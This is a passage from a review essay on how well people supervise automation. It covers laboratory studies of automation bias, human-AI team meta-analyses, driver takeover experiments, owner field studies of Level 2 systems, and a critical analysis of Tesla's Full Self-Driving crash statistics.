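The objection about the valve seems to rule out applying the nuclear study to silent failures. A driver whose car doesn't detect a lorry is dealing with failed automation, which the study did not test. The study is better evidence about a crew whose equipment correctly signals a fault elsewhere.

Jamieson and Skraaning still have a good point about the 18 experiments. In a separate exchange, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can use a student's performance on a small task to predict behaviour in a power station. *Impact of Automation*, a study of a complex control environment by Balfe and colleagues, found that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, and that workload fell even during disruptions.

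Faulty automation can impair professionals' performance, though. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers spotted conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. When the aid was imperfect, their performance dropped significantly. It tended to be worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal. In the wider dispute, researchers were still arguing in 2024 over what should count as an automation failure in an experiment.

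### Targeting and aircraft identification

In a targeting simulation by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), 18 people matched friendly artillery to enemy targets using a fallible aid. They decided faster when the aid was right. When a mostly reliable aid was wrong, their decisions suffered more if it had recommended a shot than if it had only organised the information. With a less reliable aid, both kinds of help reduced accuracy. When an aid recommends an action, the operator does not have to work out the answer herself, so she may have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

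*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control of a targeting task with two degrees of automation. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but they released the weapon than when the computer did everything. This supports giving a person an active part in the task when there is time for it.

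A much larger experiment tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right about half the time. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of those rounds. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence.

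However, people may have switched for reasons other than automation bias. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, hardly better than guessing. If they couldn't tell the aircraft apart, they had no good reason to keep their first answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

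The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of selection or of the three years between surveys.

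Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure probably overstates people's distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed a cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected the advice.

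In both surveys, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. The operator of an automatic missile battery often sees the machine's classification first, and has to find a reason to disagree with it. The surveys tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they fail to act when the machine gives no alert.

### Whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

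*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, and so beat the AI too. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The experiments therefore support the claim that a person can worsen the results of a machine that is already better than she is, but on average they don't show that supervised automation is worse than both the human and the machine.

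Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that tested people and an AI on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent. The AI alone made 27 errors per 100 reviews and the pair made 31, so people introduced 4 more errors than they caught. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help, so they caught 17 more errors per 100 than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

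By this reasoning, a Level 2 car that drives worse than its owner resembles the bird task, and supervision should help a great deal. A battery that calculates the paths of ballistic missiles is closer to the hotel reviews. The comparison is loose, because in more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems in the analysis, a person in the loop considered every case and made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A driver or missile operator on the loop can let thousands of machine decisions pass without considering any of them, and so should make fewer harmful overrides but also catch fewer of the machine's errors.

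### Two hours in a laboratory and years on duty

In the most reliable condition of Parasuraman's experiment, the software missed a fault every five minutes on average. The crude car in the supervision model makes one accident-causing error every 50,000 miles, or every 1,700 hours or so of driving at an average of 30 miles an hour. An experimenter running one two-hour session per participant would need more than 800 participants to see one such error.

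Experimenters stage failures far more often than they would happen in service. After catching one, a participant knows that the machine can fail and watches for the next, so only the first failure is a real surprise. An experiment that averages results across twenty failures per person therefore mostly measures how people perform once they have been warned.

Real supervisors might do much worse than the laboratory figures suggest. The effect of rarity was still growing at 1 per cent, and a driver may need to correct the car in far less than 1 per cent of the moments she watches it. Years without a serious error could also give her more confidence in the car than an afternoon's experiment can create. But she might also do better, because she has a strong motive to avoid a crash and, if she overlooks a stationary lorry, can usually look again, unlike someone watching a clip that lasts a third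 of a second. For these reasons, nobody can apply a miss rate from these experiments to a motorway or a missile battery.

Short experiments are even less informative about fading skill. In another part of their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one task automated. Going back to manual control caused no lasting loss of performance. To test Bainbridge's argument about skill loss, researchers would have to follow the same people for months at least.

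## Driving experiments on taking back control

In most of the laboratory tasks, a participant who noticed the machine's mistake only had to press a key. A driver has to notice that something is wrong, look up, get her hands and feet to the controls, understand the scene, choose what to do and do it. Researchers usually measure this sequence as the takeover time, which runs from the warning, or from the event itself if the car gives no warning, to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering.

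### The stages of a takeover

A driver can look at the road and touch the steering wheel well before she understands the scene. Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers with five seconds' warning looked at the road after 0.7 seconds on average and touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds. By then a sensor in the wheel would detect a driver's hands, but she might not know why she had to take over or whether there was a lorry beside her.

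Suppose a driver is taking back control because a crashed car is blocking her lane. Braking hard is safe only if nobody is close behind, and swerving is safe only if the next lane is free. To find out, she has to check her mirrors and judge how fast the other cars are moving. Skipping these checks shortens her takeover time but makes the takeover more dangerous.

### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The 129 studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers.

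Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

| Comparison within a study | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
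| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time to do it. Times ranged from 0.87 seconds, for people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to nearly 20 seconds, for people who saw a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they feel they need to. Someone with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat first. They conclude that designers would do better to give drivers more time, for instance by fitting longer-range sensors, and should not necessarily aim for a short takeover time.

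Drivers took much longer to take back control when using a handheld device than when looking at a fixed screen, partly because they had to put the device down or shift it to one hand. Zhang's own measurements suggested that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than registering the warning. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but also drive more cautiously.

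Practice makes the overall average harder to interpret. People took over about a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. A driver whose car issues its first takeover request after months of uneventful commuting has had no such practice. The averages also leave out people who never reacted, because they have no takeover time, but these people matter most for a supervisor's miss rate.

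### What a shorter warning does to the manoeuvre

In an earlier experiment at BMW on the quality of takeovers, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013, *Take over!*) put 32 of the company's employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a motorway at up to 120 km/h (75 mph). They told the participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request. After about a quarter of an hour, while the participant was busy with a visual task on a screen, the car ahead swerved to reveal a crash in the lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. Half the participants had five seconds before they would hit the wreckage, and half had seven.

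The people given five seconds started braking after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven started after 3.1. The second group therefore spent about half of the two extra seconds looking and deciding, and had the other half for the manoeuvre.

With the shorter warning, drivers relied more on the brakes and checked their mirrors less. Three of the 15 drivers whose results counted came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, but this caused no collisions because the middle lane was always empty.

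Drivers also braked or swerved somewhat harder with the shorter warning. Their peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds' warning and 5.7 m/s² with seven, but with so few participants that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that a shorter warning made the manoeuvre worse is therefore mainly the needless stops and skipped checks.

Both groups differed much more from 13 people who drove the same route by hand and came upon the same crash without warning than from each other. These manual drivers' peak accelerations averaged 2.9 m/s² when the crash appeared five seconds ahead and 1.8 m/s² when it appeared seven seconds ahead. However, they had been watching the road, so the comparison mixes the effect of automation with the effect of distraction. The comparison is fair for Level 3, which allows the driver to look away, and is relevant to how much warning such a car should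 have to give. It is much less relevant to a Level 2 driver who is watching the road as required.

### Slow drivers and stopped cars

Drivers who respond in an average time usually don't crash. William Horrey and Christopher Wickens made this point in 2007 with simulator data on how long drivers looked at a display inside the car. They showed that average and longest glances could lead to different conclusions about safety, and they modelled crash risk from the whole distribution of glance lengths.

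In an invented example, drivers look at one display in 100 glances of 1 second each, and at another in 95 glances of 0.8 seconds and five of 4.8 seconds. The average glance is 1 second for both displays. But if the car ahead brakes just as a driver begins one of the long glances, she loses 4.8 seconds before she starts to respond.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82, so the average gives some information about the slowest drivers. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and they warn against using their results to set a safe warning time.

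At 70 mph a car travels 31.3 metres per second. It covers 85 metres during an average takeover of 2.72 seconds, and 188 metres during a slow one of 6 seconds. Six seconds is slow but not extraordinary. In Gold's seven-second group, drivers first steered deliberately after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation between drivers of 1.33 seconds. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs another 70 metres to stop. An average driver needs about 155 metres in all, and a slow one about 258.

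Whether that is enough depends on when the stopped car comes into view. The table assumes three distances. In the second and third rows, another car hides the stopped one and then swerves away.

| When the stopped car becomes visible | Average takeover (2.72 s) | Slow takeover (6 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m away, on a clear, straight road | Stops with 245 m to spare | Stops with 142 m to spare |
| 156 m away (5 seconds) | Stops with about 1 m to spare | Hits it at 70 mph |
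| 94 m away (3 seconds) | Hits it at about 65 mph | Hits it at 70 mph |

A driver might avoid some of these collisions by steering, if the next lane is free. But the hidden car is realistic. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, covers two crashes. In each, the car ahead swerved round a stationary vehicle moments before a Ford hit that vehicle at over 70 mph.

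The times in the table are measured from when the stopped car appears, on the assumption that the driver immediately realises she must respond to it. In a silent failure, she may spend some of that time waiting for her own car to brake.

### When the car gives no warning

Zhang's meta-analysis provides little evidence about silent failures, because only 34 of its 520 average takeover times came from conditions without a takeover request. Across all the studies, drivers were slightly faster without a request, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but in studies that compared the two conditions directly, they were slower. Drivers without a request were probably faster overall because experimenters tended to leave it out when simulating Level 2, where drivers were already supposed to be watching.

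The most informative experiments on silent failures took place on a test track in Sweden. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, asked 106 Volvo employees to supervise a modified Volvo for half an hour while it followed another car, mostly at 70 km/h (43 mph). The Volvo steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then an obstacle, either an inflatable model car or a full rubbish bag, came briefly into view on a bend when the Volvo was about 14 seconds away from it. The car ahead swerved round the obstacle when the Volvo was about three seconds away.

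In the first experiment, the Volvo braked for the obstacle on its own, so none of the 30 participants could crash. They were asked to supervise the car but were told it could drive itself for the whole trip. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person steered before the automatic braking began, but drivers had only about a second to do so, because the braking began two seconds before impact.

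For the other two experiments, Victor and colleagues removed the automatic braking and tried to make the participants better supervisors. The 16 people in the second experiment read a short manual that stressed their responsibility and received a reminder whenever they looked away for too long. Halfway through, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five drove into the rubbish bag.

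The 60 people in the third experiment had half an hour of training, with videos, and were told explicitly that the car would not detect some obstacles. All were reminded to watch the road, and half were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen crashed, nine from the group reminded to keep their hands on the wheel and seven from the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that holding the wheel helped.

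Of the 76 people who could have crashed, 21 (28 per cent) did. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19 to 39 per cent.

The people who crashed were looking at the obstacle, and most of those the system had reminded to keep their hands on the wheel were holding it. In interviews, many said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it wouldn't. One was about to steer round the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. On a seven-point scale of trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, those who crashed averaged 6.2 and those who didn't averaged 3.8. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying their inaction.

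Misplaced trust may not be the whole explanation. Ten of the 21 said they hadn't noticed the obstacle until the car ahead swerved, although they had been looking towards it when it first came into view. Gaze was still relevant, though. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of those who crashed looked away at least once in the last five seconds before the obstacle, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided it.

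### What a gaze camera can't measure

Many carmakers use a camera to check that a Level 2 driver is watching the road. Victor's experiments partly support this, because the reminders greatly reduced long glances away. In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and in the second nobody did.

But the camera measures only where the driver is looking, which is one stage of a takeover. A driver who is about to brake and a driver who is waiting for the car to brake may be looking at the same spot. A sensor in the steering wheel covers another stage, but neither device detects whether the driver has understood that she has to act. A manufacturer who treated "eyes on the road" as proof of effective supervision would predict a miss rate close to zero in the third experiment, but the actual rate was 27 per cent.

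A less polished system would regularly remind drivers of its limits, but that may not be enough to protect them. Although Parasuraman's participants supervised changeable software much better than steady software, nearly a third of the drivers in Victor's second experiment hit the bag only 15 minutes after their car had drifted out of its lane.

Victor and colleagues did not test how many people would have hit the same obstacles while driving by hand, so their figure doesn't show how much supervision increased collisions. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared supervision with manual driving in a simulator, using three hazards that turned into real conflicts. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when supervising than when driving by hand. In manual driving, most of them responded before the hazard had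 fully developed.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a second estimate of the miss rate. In the study, 48 drivers each faced six silent failures on the same simulated city route. In 32 of the 218 events analysed, about 15 per cent, the driver did not take over at all. Drivers did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Three-quarters of the drivers had windscreen displays showing what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both. The displays had no significant direct effect on how often drivers took over.

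The true miss rate in that simulator was probably higher than 15 per cent. Wang and colleagues paused the simulation as soon as a driver braked or steered noticeably, and counted the takeover as a success without checking whether the driver would have avoided the collision. The average takeover came only about 1.1 seconds before impact, and a driver who brakes that late may still hit the pedestrian.

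The participants also had an advantage over ordinary drivers, because they had practised on one silent failure beforehand and then met another every few minutes. A miss rate also depends on how visible the hazard is, how long the driver has to respond, and how well the car has performed up to that point, so the 15 per cent and Victor's 28 per cent are not directly comparable.

### The limits of simulators and short sessions

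Participants in a simulator are in no physical danger, so they may not hurry. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues doubt that simulator studies give the exact times drivers would take on a real road, though they think the direction of an effect, such as the delay from a handheld phone, is probably the same. A test track only partly solves this problem. Two of the five people who hit the rubbish bag in Victor's second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some participants said that hitting the target was probably harmless. They might have tried harder to avoid a real lorry.

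By contrast, expecting a request makes people respond faster, as in the laboratory tasks. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant took over nine times, with each request coming at a random time between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had started. Participants could not know the exact moment, but they could be sure it was less than a minute away. Such an experiment can compare warning times, but it cannot show what happens after an hour of uneventful motorway driving.

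In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual reality headsets and steer a car that tried to overtake on a country road. In each of eight automated trials, lasting less than two minutes, the car silently took a path towards a motorcyclist. The researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions and they would have to intervene. They were studying how much control drivers felt they had, so they did not need to surprise anyone.

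Experimenters also tend to recruit the people who are easiest to find, such as students, university staff and carmakers' employees. They seldom test drivers who are drunk or exhausted, who probably account for many of the slowest responses on real roads.

Recordings of ordinary driving avoid two weaknesses of experiments, in which the danger is artificial and drivers expect the event. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems and selected 6,206 in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another car. In 66 per cent of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off. In the standard experiment, by contrast, the car issues a request and the driver responds.

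Wang and Zhou also measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 40 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was closing when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

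The danger often peaks after the driver has formally taken control, so an experiment that stops at the first touch of the pedal will often miss the most dangerous moment. This doesn't mean that the drivers made matters worse by taking over, since a car closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect, whoever applies them. Wang and Zhou's recordings include only takeovers, so they cannot show how often a driver should have intervened and didn't.

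## How drivers behave with deployed systems, and what crash rates show

Victor's drivers supervised a Volvo for half an hour on a test track, where they met a staged obstacle. Owners use similar systems for years in everyday driving. To study how they behave, researchers have put cameras in owners' cars or lent volunteers cars with cameras inside.

### What cameras in the car recorded

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, worked with MIT to lend ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues found in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021) that the longer people used the system, the more likely they were to let go of the wheel or handle a phone. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they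 get used to partial automation* reports that signs of disengagement were more than twice as likely after a month as at the start. When the same people used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering, they were no more disengaged than when driving by hand.

The researchers added 19 more people because ten is a small sample. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) compared three groups who drove the same two cars at different times, with Volvo updating the software in between. Analysts noted from the film when drivers were grooming or were busy with a phone, the car's controls, food or some other object. The table gives the share of motorway driving time they spent on these activities.

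| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Next ten | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Last nine | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first 20 drivers were initially less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand, perhaps because they didn't trust it yet, but their distraction with the system on then more than tripled. The last nine were busy with something else about a third of the time from the start. They had newer software and drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups, and their training stressed the system's benefits, whereas the others had heard more about its limits. Any of these could explain the difference.

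The evidence that distraction grows over weeks is weaker than the table suggests. In the second fortnight, the first 20 drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of only about 1.6 hours of the analysed driving, so a few long distractions, such as meals, could have shifted the percentages. For the original ten, the rise in hands-free driving was statistically significant, but the overall rise in distraction was not. The last nine drivers provided much more footage, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. Their distraction was high throughout but was not found to grow.

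Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, compared where drivers looked just before and just after switching Autopilot off, when the driver, the car and usually the road were the same. They used 290 non-emergency disengagements from motorway driving. With Autopilot on, drivers spent less time looking at the road, checked mirrors and other driving-related places less often, and looked more at their laps and the centre screen. Of those lap and centre-screen glances, 22 per cent lasted over two seconds. Part of the difference may come from the drivers' reasons for switching off, since someone who takes over before a junction has a reason to look up.

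*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, suggests that drivers relax almost as soon as they switch Autopilot on. Glances down and to the centre screen increased immediately, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent. This is consistent with the finding of growth over weeks, because an owner may take a month to learn to trust the system and from then on relax as soon as she switches it on.

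Tesla draws a more reassuring conclusion from its own monitoring. *Article 39* is evidence that the company assembled to win European approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, only 2.5 per cent had an attention warning in the seven seconds beforehand. But a driver who satisfies the monitoring system may still fail to act, as some of Victor's drivers did. Tesla also found that drivers made a relevant visual check before changing lanes more often with FSD than without it. Those drivers were trained Tesla staff, though, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check.

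### The MIT study that found drivers vigilant

The best evidence on the other side is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", in which something on the road called for a response. Annotators judged that the driver responded in time in every one. According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, the driver acted before the situation developed in about nine cases out of ten.

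This does not show that the miss rate was zero, because Fridman's team started from moments when Autopilot went off, so the sample would not include an error that the driver never noticed and got away with. The data also contained no crashes, but the team would have needed far more driving to expect one. The cars covered 323,384 miles, of which 34.8 per cent, or about 113,000 miles, were on Autopilot. If Autopilot made one accident-causing error every 50,000 miles, as the crude car in the supervision model does, the drivers would have met two or three. Even with the 28 per cent miss rate from Victor's test track, they would have had roughly an even chance of catching them all.

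The choice of drivers may also have improved the results. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist and frequent critic of Tesla's safety claims, points out that the researchers recruited owners partly through Tesla forums, whose members might want to make the system look good. Fridman and his colleagues acknowledged that their drivers were unusually keen on technology and included no teenagers, and that behaviour might get worse over a longer period. They also thought Autopilot's frequent imperfections might have kept people alert, in which case drivers could be less vigilant with a smoother system.

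The MIT result and the glance studies are compatible if drivers look away when the road seems easy and look back when it seems difficult. Drivers who do this would cope with most roadworks and awkward merges, but they would miss an error the car makes without warning on an empty, straight motorway, where nothing prompts them to look up.

Many owners do not think of themselves as supervisors. In 2022 Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS published a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Survey answers do not show how people actually drive, but the large differences between systems mean that crash results for one maker's owners may not hold for another's.

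### Crash rates with and without partial automation

A system that holds its lane steadily might prevent enough crashes to offset those caused by a less attentive driver. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for a net effect in police-reported crashes from 17 American states. She compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. She concentrated on crashes that partial automation might prevent, such as running into the car ahead and drifting out of the lane on motorways.

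For the BMWs, the rate of lane-departure crashes was 11 per cent lower with partial automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On motorways, the Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than those with emergency braking alone, and 25 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane-departure prevention alone.

Cicchino then ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and it often can't operate. The Nissans with the system still had 43 per cent fewer rear-end crashes there and 31 per cent fewer lane departures, although the advantage should have disappeared if ProPILOT Assist were preventing the crashes. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably accounts for at least part of the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the advantage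 in lane departures was greater in the dark. By contrast, cars with emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes on motorways as cars without it, in line with earlier research.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an organisation affiliated with IIHS, found that neither the Nissan nor the BMW system reduced claims further once a car had emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. A separate study of General Motors cars with Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk either.

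These studies recorded which cars had the system but not when drivers were using it, so they could miss a large effect on crashes while it was on. In an earlier trial that Cicchino cites, drivers of Volvos with Pilot Assist used it for between 8 and 20 per cent of their motorway miles on average. If BMW drivers used theirs for 20 per cent, and it halved their crashes while it was on, their overall crash rate would fall by only 10 per cent. Cicchino found almost exactly that difference and could not distinguish it from chance. If they used it for 10 per cent of their miles and it doubled their crashes while it was on, the overall rate would rise by 10 per cent, and her data could not rule that out either. The research gives no good reason to buy partial automation for safety, but it also doesn't show that drivers would be safer without it. The cars were early designs, from the 2013 to 2019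 model years.

### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's cars send back data that show when its system is on. In early 2026 the company reported one "major collision" per 5.3 million miles driven with FSD engaged in North America over the previous 12 months, according to Teslarati (2026), a news site that follows Tesla. The figure for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as emergency braking, was one per 2.18 million miles. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), from Drive Tesla Canada, reports two more figures from the same release: one per 855,000 miles for older Teslas without those features, and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, about an eighth of the distance reported for FSD.

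Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without setting off such a restraint. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds beforehand. This rule is fair to critics because it prevents Tesla from blaming the driver for a crash in which the system switched off, or the driver grabbed the wheel, at the last moment.

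**Road type.** Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for road type and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. Tesla now publishes rates for each class of road. The table covers January to October 2025 in North America.

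| Road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | By hand, with active safety features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Main roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Busier town streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Across all roads combined, FSD had 61 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than hand-driven cars. But 63 per cent of FSD's miles were on motorways, compared with 46 per cent for hand-driven cars. On the same mix of roads as FSD, hand-driven cars would have had about 752 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles. FSD had 382, or 49 per cent fewer, so road type explains some of the gap but far from all of it.

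Tesla concedes that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complex the situation is. An owner can use FSD on a dry afternoon and drive manually in a snowstorm. She may also take over when the road ahead looks difficult, and if she crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash. People who choose to use FSD may also be more or less careful drivers than those who don't.

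Tesla includes only cars with its newest hardware in the FSD group, but cars of various ages in the hand-driven group. The age gap is much larger in the comparison with the average American driver, because the average vehicle on North American roads is over 12 years old. A hand-driven Tesla with active safety features goes 3.3 times as far between major collisions as Tesla's "U.S. average". Much of FSD's eightfold headline advantage therefore comes from comparing fairly new Teslas with everyone else's cars.

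One of Tesla's studies deals with the age problem by using only new-hardware cars whose owners had enabled FSD. FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million motorway lane changes, while people changing lanes by hand had 528 in 106 million. FSD's rate was about a hundred times lower, but skill alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The software can wait for an easy gap, while a person may be swerving round debris or about to miss an exit, so the two sets of lane changes were probably quite different.

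**What counts as a crash.** Tesla bases its "U.S. average" on a federal sample of police-recorded crashes in which at least one car needed towing, and it counts all the vehicles involved. A car can need towing without its airbags going off, and the other car may have only a dent, so this probably makes the average driver look worse than Tesla's definition would. Unreported crashes have the opposite effect. These problems do not affect the comparison between Teslas, but missing pedestrian collisions might. A two-tonne car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h from the impact itself, so a fatal collision could fall below both of Tesla's thresholds.

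Factors unrelated to FSD could account for the whole 49 per cent difference only if they made hand-driven miles about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same class of road. No single factor seems likely to have that large an effect, but newer cars and easier conditions both favour FSD, and their effects multiply. The figures make it unlikely that supervised FSD was much more dangerous in 2025 than driving the same sort of car by hand, but they don't establish that it halved the number of crashes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, took part in a check of how Tesla had classified and counted the collisions. Such a check can catch recording errors, but it doesn't address whether the comparison was a fair one.

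Tesla's data also offers a rough test of Flemisch's "unsafe valley". Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's major-collision rate on busier town streets fell by 43 per cent, while owners drove about four and a half times as many miles with it. If the software improved, as Tesla says, drivers did not become inattentive fast enough to cancel the benefit. On motorways the rate rose by 17 per cent, but the 2024 figure is based on only 29 collisions, so the rise could well be chance. The mix of drivers also changed as more people used the system, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

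In the newest claims, from July 2026, Tesla said that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five EU countries (Thai, 2026). At its North American rate, FSD would have had about eight major collisions over that distance, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio substantially.

### Why the federal crash database cannot settle it

Since mid-2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on shortly beforehand. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total.

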